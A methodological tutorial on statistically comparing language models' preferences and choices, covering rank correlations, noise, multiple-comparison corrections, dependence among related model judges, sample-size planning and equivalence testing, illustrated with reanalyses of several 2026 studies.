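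In March 2025, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 for recommendations on ten topics, such as laptops, hotel chains and universities (*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, 2026). Each topic had 207 questions, written for nine kinds of user, such as budget-conscious and health-conscious users. The models answered freely. GPT-4o then extracted up to five recommendations from each reply, repeating the extraction five times, and the researchers kept the names that it extracted most often.

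To check whether the preferences were stable, they ran each topic five times and calculated Spearman's correlation between the runs. These correlations compare each model with itself, not with another model. For laptops, every correlation was at least 0.952. Many were 0.988, with a reported p-value of 9.31 × 10⁻⁸.

Checking that p-value requires the number of brands in the ranking, which can be worked out from the correlations. With ten untied items, the four highest values of ρ below 1 are 0.988, 0.976, 0.964 and 0.952, exactly the values in the tables. The t approximation with ten items also reproduces the printed p-value. But ten items have only 3,628,800 possible orders, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is the exact value for identical rankings. The tables print 0.00 for that case. For a ρ of 0.988, the exact p-value is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 59 times the printed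 one.

The correction does not affect the paper's conclusion. Even the lowest correlation, 0.952, has an exact p-value of about 0.0001, and Rienecker and colleagues claim only that the values are below 0.001. The correlations are more useful than the p-values because they show that the order of the brands hardly changed from run to run. The p-values only give evidence that the rankings are related, which anyone would expect from two runs of the same model on the same questions.

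The paper also cites a Kruskal-Wallis test as evidence, with p = 0.99 for each model. That test compares the general level of the numbers in each run without matching them by brand. Swapping Dell's and Lenovo's counts in one run would not change the result, so the test adds little to the rank correlations.

### How noise changes a ranking

Most comparisons of models have noisier ranks than the brand audit. Suppose a model's true shares for its two favorite options are 40% and 35%. In a sample of 50 independent answers, the second option will have the higher count about 31% of the time, and the two will tie about 6% of the time. With 500 answers, the second option will still have the higher count about 9% of the time. Options with shares of 60% and 10% would almost never appear in the wrong order.

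Random errors of this kind usually pull the correlation between two models toward zero, because the errors in one model's ranks are unrelated to those in the other's. Spearman also proposed a formula for this effect:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

A model's reliability here is the correlation between two separate runs of that model. The formula is only approximate for ranks, but it implies that if two models each have a reliability of 0.6, they would correlate at about 0.6 with each other even if their true orders were identical. Researchers can therefore run each model twice and compare the correlation between models with the correlations within them. Errors that the models share make the correlation too high. This happens, for example, if both models favor whichever option comes first and the researcher never changes the order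 of the options.

A low correlation can mean that two models have different preferences or that one of them has hardly any. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 12 models and several lists of sources, including 60 news outlets. In the direct version of the test, a model saw two outlets' names and ranked them by journalistic standards. In the indirect version, it chose between two articles with essentially the same content but different outlets' names attached. The researchers ranked the outlets by the percentage of comparisons each won and used Kendall's tau to compare the models' rankings.

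Models with strong preferences mostly agreed with each other, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models correlated weakly with all the others. The spread of the percentages helps explain this. In the direct test, the standard deviation of GPT-4.1 Mini's percentages was 29 points, about what a perfectly consistent ordering of 60 outlets would produce, while Llama 3.2 1B's was under 7 points. Llama 3.2 1B's ranking depended on small gaps that an incidental detail could reverse, so its low correlations are weak evidence that it trusts different outlets.

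When the models chose between identical products from different online shops, two of the small models favored no shop, and Khan and colleagues left their cells in the correlation charts empty. The position habit described earlier could also produce this result. A third model's percentages had a standard deviation of only 0.01 points. Software can still calculate a correlation from such small differences, so researchers should check the spread of the counts before interpreting a rank correlation.

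The correlation between a model's own direct and indirect rankings also varied widely. Two models with similar stated rankings may therefore make different choices in practice.

### Resampling answers and generalizing to new items

To estimate how much of the uncertainty in ρ comes from noisy counts, a researcher can use the bootstrap described earlier, resampling each model's 50 answers and recalculating ρ each time.

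For the options in the main example, Models A and B have a ρ of 0.87, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 1. Model B chose options 1 and 2 equally often, so option 2 ranks above option 1 in almost half of the resamples. Model A's options 2 and 3, chosen 12 and 8 times, swap ranks in about 15%. Both happen in about 7% of resamples, which makes ρ −0.5. The 50 answers per model are therefore very weak evidence of whether the two models rank the options alike.

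Resampling adds more noise to counts that are already noisy, so the resampled correlations tend to be lower than the original, and their average is not a better estimate. If the answers come from several prompts, the researcher should resample whole prompts, as in the previous section.

The interval applies only to the items in the study. If an assistant can do only three things about an invoice, there are no other options to generalize to, and the researcher needs only ρ and its interval. Scenarios, however, usually stand for a wider range of situations. Two models might rank ten scenarios alike by luck, and repeating the same scenarios more times would not reveal this.

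If the scenarios are a random sample, a common way to approximate a 95% confidence interval for ρ is to take the inverse hyperbolic tangent of ρ, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1.06/(*n* − 3)), and convert the two limits back with the hyperbolic tangent. For the ten prompts with a ρ of 0.57, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9.

Related items also provide less evidence than separate ones. The 60 news outlets in the study by Khan and colleagues include Fox News, Fox Business and Fox News's opinion section, and both the Associated Press and its fact-checking service. Two models that both distrust Fox will agree on all three Fox entries. An ordinary p-value is calculated as if these were three separate pieces of evidence, so it overstates how well the agreement would carry over to other outlets.

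### Same order, different choices

Two models can rank the options identically and still choose them with different probabilities. If one model chooses three options 60, 30 and 10 times and another chooses them 40, 35 and 25 times, ρ is 1, but a chi-square test gives a statistic of 10.8 and p ≈ 0.0045.

In the brand audit, the three models had the same favorite in five of the ten topics. All three recommended Marriott more often than any other hotel, but it appeared in 77% of GPT-4o's top-five lists, 64% of Gemini's and only 43% of DeepSeek's. Someone who wanted to know whether switching models would affect Marriott's business would need these percentages.

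A distance between distributions measures how far apart two models' shares are, which ranks leave out. The simplest is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For the counts above, it is (20 + 5 + 15)/2 = 20 percentage points, so at least 20% of one model's answers would have to change to match the other's shares.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, mentioned in the first section, compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. With *p* and *q* for the models' shares of each option and *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, it is

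JS = ½ Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* × ln(*q*/*m*)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when the models never choose the same option. In this example, it is 0.028. If both models give *n* answers, multiplying the divergence by 4*n* gives the G-test statistic, so the divergence is an effect size for that test. Like Cramér's V, it is biased upward. For two identical models with *k* options, it averages about (*k* − 1)/(4*n*), or 0.005 here.

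The next table compares the measures for three invented pairs of models, with 100 answers from each model.

| Counts for the two models | ρ | Total variation distance | JS divergence | Chi-square p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 and 40, 35, 25 | 1 | 20 points | 0.028 | 0.0045 |
| 60, 30, 10 and 30, 60, 10 | 0.5 | 30 points | 0.051 | below 0.0001 |
| 35, 33, 32 and 32, 33, 35 | −1 | 3 points | 0.0007 | 0.87 |

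In the third pair, as in the first section's example of reversed rankings, ρ is −1 although the two models choose almost identically.

### When there are hundreds of options

When there are many options, a full ranking consists mostly of items the models rarely choose, and the order of those items is largely noise. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared the five most probable airports in each distribution. One of their measures is the Jaccard index, the number of airports in both top fives divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the two sets match and 0.67 if they differ by one airport. It ignores the order within the top five and the size of the probabilities.

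When the same model stated its distribution repeatedly, the average Jaccard index was 0.72, and 36 of 74 pairs of samples had identical top fives. Most of the variation was among the less likely airports. Different models agreed much less. The 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter Llama models had the same favorite airport for only 30% (±20 points) of the 20 traveler profiles, and their average top-five agreement was 0.12.

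The paper defines this agreement score as the share of cases in which two models have identical top fives. But it also reports that this never happened for these two models, which would make the score zero. The 0.12 therefore appears to be an average overlap, equivalent to about one shared airport or fewer. That is low, though two random sets of five from 300 airports would share only 0.08 airports on average.

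Huang and colleagues also calculated Spearman's correlation over the top five and reported values above 0.95 once a model's distribution had settled. For two rankings of five items without ties, ρ can be 1 or 0.9 but nothing in between, so a value such as 0.96 must be an average over several comparisons. The measure works best for comparing a model with itself. If two models' top fives barely overlap, the researcher has to decide what rank to give an airport that appears in only one of them, and that decision can determine the result.

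Jensen-Shannon figures from different studies may not be on the same scale. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms, which raise the maximum from 0.69 to 1, and others report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. The paper uses all three versions in different tables. For example, the divergence of 0.36 between the two larger Llama models is equivalent to a distance of 0.60.

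How researchers obtain the distributions also matters. In the test that produced O'Hare 300 times, raising the temperature to 1.0 added only one other airport, Chicago Midway, in 3% of the answers. When the model stated percentages, it spread them over about 35 airports. At both temperatures, the divergence between its choices and its stated percentages was above 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two models could therefore state very different distributions and still choose the same airport every time.

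## How should more than two models be compared?

Most studies include more than two models. *M* models form *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, so three models give 3 pairs, four give 6 and eight give 28. If eight identical models choose between two options, with large and equal samples, and every pair is tested at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 51%. It would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%, if the 28 tests were independent, but each model appears in seven of them, so an unusual set of answers from one model affects all seven.

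Researchers can control either of two error rates over a family of tests, such as the comparisons of every pair of models in a study. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the significant results, with the share counted as zero when no result is significant. The Bonferroni and Holm procedures control the family-wise error rate, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. For *m* tests and a level of 0.05, the three procedures work as follows.

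**Bonferroni:** call a result significant if its p-value is at or below 0.05/*m*.

**Holm:**

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it are significant.

**Benjamini-Hochberg:**

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
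2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/*m*, the next with 0.05 × 2/*m*, and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant.

Holm's procedure suits a study that makes a definite claim about each pair, where one false claim would matter. It finds every difference that Bonferroni finds, and sometimes more, with the same protection against false claims. Bonferroni remains useful for confidence intervals, because the researcher only has to raise each interval's confidence level to 1 − 0.05/*m*. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search through many pairs for differences to study further, where a few false leads do little harm. Its guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, whereas the other two work under any dependence.

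The choice can change the conclusion. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, to find out which neighbors in the ranking really differed. There are only eight pairs of neighbors, but Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of models because a ranking implies a comparison between every pair. With this correction, three gaps between neighbors, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, were not significant.

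The unadjusted p-values for these three gaps are roughly 0.02 to 0.03, and the other 33 are much smaller. The smallest of the three is above Holm's threshold of 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so the procedure stops there. All three gaps get an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, all 36 pairs would be significant, because the threshold for the largest p-value is 0.05. Chandrahas did not have the answers to individual questions and so could not run a matched test, which would probably have more power.

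The five significant gaps between neighbors all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036. This is 36 times 0.0001, the smallest p-value that a Monte Carlo test with 9,999 shuffles can give. Larger families of tests therefore need more shuffles. With 36 pairs and only 499 shuffles, even the strongest possible result would have a Bonferroni-adjusted p-value of 0.072.

### A significant table with no significant pair

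In the main example, the omnibus test of all three models gave p = 0.043. Separate chi-square tests of the three pairs give these results:

| Pair | χ² | p-value | Bonferroni-adjusted | Holm-adjusted | Benjamini-Hochberg-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 8.13 | 0.017 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| A and B | 4.22 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| B and C | 1.93 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

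No pair passes any of the three corrections, but this is consistent with the omnibus result. The omnibus test combines the differences among all three models and has to pass only one threshold, while each pairwise test leaves out a third of the answers and has to pass a stricter threshold. The data can therefore be good evidence that the models do not all choose alike without being strong enough to show that any particular pair differs. Models A and C also miss only narrowly, with a χ² of 8.13 against a corrected threshold of 8.19. If one of Model C's answers had been option 3 instead of option 1, the pair's p-value would have been 0.009, which passes all three corrections.

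With exactly three models, a less strict rule also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. The researcher tests each pair at 0.05, but only if the omnibus test is significant. If all three models are identical, the omnibus test is not significant 95% of the time, and the researcher stops there. If they are not all identical, at most one pair can be, so only one of the pairwise tests can produce a false positive. Models A and C differ significantly under this rule. The researcher must choose the rule before seeing the p-values.

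The rule fails for four models, because two could share one set of probabilities and the other two another set. In a large sample, the omnibus test would then almost always be significant, and the tests of the two identical pairs would produce at least one false positive nearly 10% of the time.

If the researcher did choose this rule in advance, Model A differs significantly from Model C but not from Model B. These results do not show that B and C differ. Model B chose option 1 in 40% of its answers, between Model A's 60% and Model C's 32%, and comparing B and C directly gives p = 0.38. The difference between the two extremes can be large enough to detect even when the differences between each of them and the middle model are too small.

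### Four models and 2,000 headlines

This pattern also occurs in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 to react to 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines as if the models could feel emotions. The models rated each headline on six scales, including mood, fear and confidence, once unlabelled and once labelled as false or true. The researchers ran every prompt six times, once for each order of the three options, and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed.

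Six scales in four conditions gave 24 omnibus tests. All had p-values below 0.001, with Cramér's V between 0.10 and 0.87. The researchers then compared the six pairs of models in each condition and scale, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. For confidence ratings of unlabeled false headlines, the results were as follows:

| Pair | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Llama | 114.18 | below 0.001 |
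| Llama and Nemotron | 83.33 | below 0.001 |
| Llama and Claude | 76.55 | below 0.001 |
| GPT and Claude | 14.55 | below 0.001 |
| GPT and Nemotron | 6.00 | 0.050 |
| Nemotron and Claude | 1.75 | 0.417 |

GPT and Claude differ significantly, but neither differs significantly from Nemotron.

The correction treats each set of six tests as its own family, although the analysis contains 144 pairwise tests. For unlabeled false headlines, 33 of the 36 pairs have p-values below the threshold of 0.0083. If the family were all 144 tests, the threshold would be 0.00035 and 31 of the 36 would fall below it. The difference between GPT and Claude in the table, with a p-value of 0.0007, would no longer be significant.

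The researchers call these tests exploratory because they pool the ratings without accounting for repeated ratings of the same headlines. For their main conclusions, they used ordinal logistic regression, a method for ordered categories, to estimate how much the label changed each model's ratings, and they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole headlines. Claude, for instance, rated itself "confident" about 22% of the unlabeled false headlines and 99.6% of the labeled ones. The regression does not compare the models with each other, so the evidence for differences between them still comes from the exploratory tests.

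Ignoring the shared headlines probably makes the tests too cautious here. Each model contributes at most one rating per headline to a test, so the only clustering is between different models' ratings of the same headline. If all the models tend to give alarming headlines more worried ratings, the ordinary test understates the evidence for a difference between models, as in the matched designs described earlier. A Stuart-Maxwell test on the headlines both models rated would use the matching, and could change a borderline result such as the one for GPT and Nemotron.

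A second experiment shows where the false discovery rate is useful. The models rated headlines while playing people of different races, genders and ages, which gave 368 usable estimates of a persona's effect. If no persona had an effect, about 18 of these would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. The researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 368, and nearly all the significant results stayed significant.

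### Do several models rank the options alike?

When more than two models rank the same items, Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*, measures their overall agreement. The researcher adds up the ranks that each item receives from all *M* models. If the models agree, some items have low sums and others high ones, but if their rankings are unrelated, the sums tend to be similar. For *n* items without ties, with rank sums *Rᵢ* and an average sum of *R̄*,

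*W* = 12 Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)² / (*M*²(*n*³ − *n*))

*W* is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when all the sums are equal. Suppose three models rank five items (these rankings are invented and separate from the main example):

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Model F | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 14 |

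The average sum is 9 and the squared deviations from it add up to 76, so *W* = 912/1,080 = 0.84. Without ties, *W* also gives the average of the Spearman correlations between all pairs of models:

average ρ = (*M* × *W* − 1) / (*M* − 1)

The three correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average is 0.77, the same value the formula gives. The average correlation is easier to compare across studies than *W* because, when models rank items at random, it is about zero for any number of models, while *W* averages 1/*M*, which is 0.33 for three models and 0.125 for eight.

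The Friedman test gives a p-value for *W*. Its statistic is

χ² = *M*(*n* − 1)*W*

and it approximately follows the chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom if the rankings are unrelated. Here it is 10.13 with 4 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.038. With so few rankings, the approximation is poor. If we fix Model D's ranking, there are 14,400 possible pairs of rankings for the other two models, and 112 of them give a *W* at least as large as the observed one, so the exact p-value is 0.0078.

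A significant result means that the rankings agree more than random ones would, but individual models can still disagree with the rest. If five models rank five items identically and a sixth ranks them in exactly the reverse order, *W* is 0.44 and the Friedman test gives p = 0.03. The correlations between every pair of models would show the disagreement, because the sixth model has a correlation of −1 with each of the others.

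The meaning of a significant Friedman test also depends on what is ranked. If models rank options, a significant result is evidence that the models agree. Keough compared Gemini generations by ranking the models themselves, so the significant result is evidence that the generations differ in a consistent direction.

### Is one model closer to a second than to a third?

Researchers often present the Spearman correlations between all pairs of models as a matrix. Entries that share a model are generally dependent, because any noise in Model A's ranking affects every correlation that involves Model A. The entries also limit each other's possible values. If Model A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C cannot be below 0.62. The ten correlations among five models are therefore not independent observations, so an ordinary t-test is unsuitable for comparing groups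 of entries.

To test whether Model A's ranking is closer to Model B's than to Model C's, the researcher can resample the items:

1. Draw as many items as the study has, at random and with replacement, and keep all three models' counts for each item together.
2. Rank the drawn items for each model and subtract the correlation between A and C from the correlation between A and B.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as an interval.

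If the whole interval is above zero, the data support the claim that A is closer to B. If the items are the only ones of interest, the researcher should resample the answers instead, as with a single correlation.

Keeping the models' counts for each scenario together can change the conclusion. Suppose there are 100 scenarios and the correlation is 0.6 between Models A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C. A large-sample formula for ordinary correlations gives a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.36 for the difference between the first two correlations. Treating those two correlations as if they came from separate sets of scenarios would widen the interval to about −0.01 to 0.41, which includes zero. Even a significant difference may only mean that Model C's ranking is noisier than Model B's.

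### One meaningful correlation out of ten?

In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) measured how much 100 adjectives in the prompt, such as "academic" and "plain", changed five models' accuracy on MMLU questions. Malmqvist ranked the adjectives by their impact on each model and calculated the correlation for each of the ten pairs of models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.440. Malmqvist calls this "the only statistically meaningful correlation" and attributes it to the two models' shared lineage. The correlation was 0.123 between Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B, and −0.036 between DeepSeek-R1 and o3.

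The correlation of 0.440 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. With 100 adjectives, its p-value is about 0.000005, and the correction requires a correlation of only about 0.28. The other two correlations have p-values of 0.22 and 0.72. These calculations treat the adjectives as independent, which overstates the evidence if some have similar meanings, but 0.440 is well above the threshold.

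The evidence for the lineage explanation is much weaker. Only one of the ten pairs consists of two models from the same developer. If the developer made no difference, that pair would still have the highest correlation one time in ten, so p = 0.10, and testing more adjectives could not lower that p-value. Malmqvist later compared two sizes of Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found a correlation of 0.182 (p = 0.069). The paper describes this as a faint sign of lineage. But the smaller Llama had a correlation of 0.061 with Phi-3, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.4).

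The correlations near zero are also weak evidence that models respond to different adjectives, because the rankings may be mostly noise. Phi-3's ten most influential adjectives accounted for 13.0% of the total impact on MMLU, compared with 10% if all 100 adjectives had been equally influential, so the ranking depends on very small differences. Phi-3's ranking on ARC-Challenge also had almost no correlation with its ranking on MMLU (0.002), and the same was true of Llama 3 70B (0.019). Malmqvist concludes that the influential words depend on the task, but unreliable rankings would also produce correlations near zero. Ranking the adjectives separately on two halves of the MMLU questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

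Malmqvist tested whether the ten most influential adjectives for each model had real effects. All 50 tests gave p-values below 0.001. But Malmqvist picked those adjectives because they had the largest effects in the same data, so the correction for multiple tests should cover all 500 combinations of adjective and model. The Bonferroni threshold for 500 tests is 0.0001.

### Are related models independent evidence?

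A researcher who finds the same preference in eight models may want to conclude that language models in general have it. This requires treating the eight as a sample of language models in general, but models that share training data, methods or a developer may resemble one another. The best measurements of this resemblance come from research on model judges, language models that grade or compare other models' answers. Researchers often let several judges vote, hoping that their errors will cancel out.

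Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they erred independently. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.39, gives an effective number of about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used the same formula for other panels:

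| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Ignoring this dependence can produce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 pairs of responses and used two tests to check whether their ten open judges preferred one kind of response to the other. The first test counted all 1,000 votes as independent, and the second treated each pair as one observation. In one category of tasks, the first test was significant and the second was not in 28% of the sets. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of the sets.

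Models from the same family are often more alike, but not always. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, examined 18 models from six families, or 153 pairs. They estimated how often each pair would fail the same question if only the question's difficulty linked their failures, and compared this with how often the pair actually did. They controlled the false discovery rate with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is sensible when testing so many pairs. Two Llama models had the strongest dependence, but the next strongest was between a Llama and a Qwen model. Kuai and colleagues do not identify the cause.

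Hossain and colleagues found even less of a family pattern among the most capable models. The average error correlation was 0.42 between capable models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between the capable models and the smaller open ones. Choosing models from different companies may therefore add less variety than choosing models of different capability.

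All these studies measure errors on tasks with a reference answer. A preference doesn't have one, so their exact figures do not carry over to choices such as whether to tell a supplier about a billing error. But the same influences could make models' choices alike, so a researcher needs a reason to assume that they are independent.

Suppose eight models all choose to tell the supplier in most of their answers. If the models were independent draws from a wider population of models, a two-sided sign test would give p = 2/2⁸ = 0.008. If they come from three developers and each developer's models behave alike, there are only three independent units, and the test gives p = 2/2³ = 0.25. This still assumes that the developers are independent of each other. The four models in the headline study come from four companies, so even if all four show the same result, the sign test gives a p-value of at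 least 0.125 for a claim about models in general, however many headlines each model rates.

More answers and more scenarios do not solve this problem. Kohli's 95% interval for the effective number of judges, 2.07 to 2.31, comes from resampling the items, so it applies only to those nine judges. The tests in the earlier sections can support a claim about the eight named models, which does not assume that they represent others. For a claim about language models in general, the researcher should include models from several developers and at several levels of capability, average results within each family before testing, and check whether the finding holds when each family is left out in turn.

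## How many answers and scenarios are needed, and what does a null result mean?

A study with too few answers can miss a real difference. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a difference they want to detect and with what power, usually 80%, and calculating the sample size they need.

For a chi-square test, the usual measure of the difference is Cohen's *w*, or √(χ²/*n*), which is Cramér's V without the adjustment for the size of the table. To plan a study, the researcher calculates *w* from assumed probabilities:

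*w* = √(Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² / *p*₀)

Here *p*₁ is a cell's share of all answers if the models differ as the researcher assumes, and *p*₀ is its share if they do not differ. The number of answers from all the models together is

*n* = λ / *w*²

where λ (lambda) is the average amount by which the difference raises the chi-square statistic. For 80% power at the 0.05 level, λ must be 7.85 with 1 degree of freedom, 9.63 with 2 and 11.94 with 4.

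| Cohen's *w* | 1 degree of freedom | 2 degrees of freedom | 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 785 | 964 | 1,194 |
| 0.2 | 197 | 241 | 299 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 108 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 39 | 48 |

Newsom (2026) gets the same 88 from G*Power, a free program for power calculations. Pingouin, a Python library, has a function that does this calculation for other significance levels and powers.

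The main example has a *w* of 0.26, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 182 answers. The example has only 150, which gives it a power of about 71%. But the observed *w* is biased upward, just as V is. Correcting for the bias lowers *w* to about 0.20, which raises the number of answers needed to 307 and lowers the example's power to about 46%. Even a large study gives only a rough estimate of *w*. Real Statistics' *Basic Concepts* has an example with three rows, three columns and 500 cases, where *w* is 0.24 and its 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.32. A new study based on those limits could need from about 115 to 600 answers.

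It is therefore better to start from the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If a firm would choose between two models because one tells the supplier about the error 60% of the time and the other 40%, *w* is 0.2 and the researcher needs 99 answers from each model. With 50 from each, the power is only 52%. If the researcher compares three models in pairs and uses a Bonferroni correction, each pair needs about 30% more answers.

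### Repeats or new prompts?

These sample sizes apply only to independent answers. If the answers are clustered, the researcher has to multiply the sample size by the design effect. A design effect of 2, as in the earlier example with five repeats per prompt, raises the required number of answers from 182 to about 363.

The next table shows ways to divide 200 calls to each model among prompts, assuming a correlation of 0.25 between answers to the same prompt. The last column gives the smallest gap between two models' shares that the study would detect with 80% power, if both shares are near 50% and each model has its own prompts.

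| Prompts | Repeats of each | Effective sample size per model | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 15 | 51 points |
| 10 | 20 | 35 | 34 points |
| 20 | 10 | 62 | 25 points |
| 40 | 5 | 100 | 20 points |
| 100 | 2 | 160 | 16 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 14 points |

Even unlimited repeats of four prompts would lower the smallest detectable gap only from 51 points to about 50. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the disadvantage of repeats compared with new prompts, because some of the variation between prompts cancels out. Repeats would be as useful as new prompts only if every change of wording affected both models equally.

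Miller provides a formula for the smallest detectable difference between two models on a shared set of questions. In one of his examples, there are 198 questions, each model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. Under these assumptions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 percentage points. Unlimited repeats would reduce it to 5.7 points. Spending the same 1,980 calls on different questions would reduce it to 4.1. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5 for the first two figures, apparently because he used a variance that fits a correlation of one third.)

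*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested several ways to divide a fixed number of calls on MMLU. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation based on a small pilot study. The pilot-based allocation added new questions first and tried other wordings once the questions ran out.

A researcher who has a model classify free-text replies may gain more from spending on a second classifier than on more prompts. Messing also studied safety ratings by three judge models, where the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the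 original cost.

Repeats are still useful for estimating how strongly answers to the same prompt are correlated, which requires at least two answers to some prompts. They also help when there are no more scenarios to add. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for sampling from a fixed benchmark, in which the variance due to the choice of items falls to zero once the sample includes every item. The remaining variance comes from noise in the answers, which more repeats reduce.

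Dividing outputs well between tasks and repeats can greatly reduce the number needed. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs per configuration this way on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Random sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match that.

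### How many items does a rank correlation need?

For Spearman's correlation, the approximation used earlier for the confidence interval also gives the number of ranked items needed for 80% power at the 0.05 level:

*n* = 3 + 1.06 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(*ρ*))²

Here atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 31 items, detecting 0.7 takes 15, and detecting 0.3 takes 90. With the ten prompts in the earlier example, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about 29% of the time.

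More answers per item make the ranks more reliable. If each model's ranking has a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.35, and detecting it takes 66 items. More answers per item can reduce the number of items needed toward 31, but not below it.

### Testing whether two models are equivalent

In the main example, the test comparing Models B and C gave p = 0.38. Model B told the supplier 8 percentage points more often than Model C, and the 95% interval for that gap runs from −11 to 27 points. The data are compatible with both no difference and a difference large enough to matter to the firm.

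To show that two models are practically the same, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The most common is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. Test the null hypothesis that Model B's true share exceeds Model C's by at least the margin.
3. Test the null hypothesis that Model C's true share exceeds Model B's by at least the margin.
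4. Conclude that the models are equivalent within the margin only if both tests are significant.

With each test at the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval for Models B and C runs from about −8 to 24 points, so the data show neither equivalence within 10 points nor a significant difference. The comparison is therefore inconclusive.

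A difference can also be statistically significant yet small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' accuracy on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Four models' accuracy differed significantly between the languages, but by at most 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

Equivalence tests often need large samples. If two models' true rates of choosing an option are both 40%, a test with a margin of 10 percentage points needs about 412 independent answers from each model for 80% power. Halving the margin to 5 points roughly quadruples that number, to 1,645.

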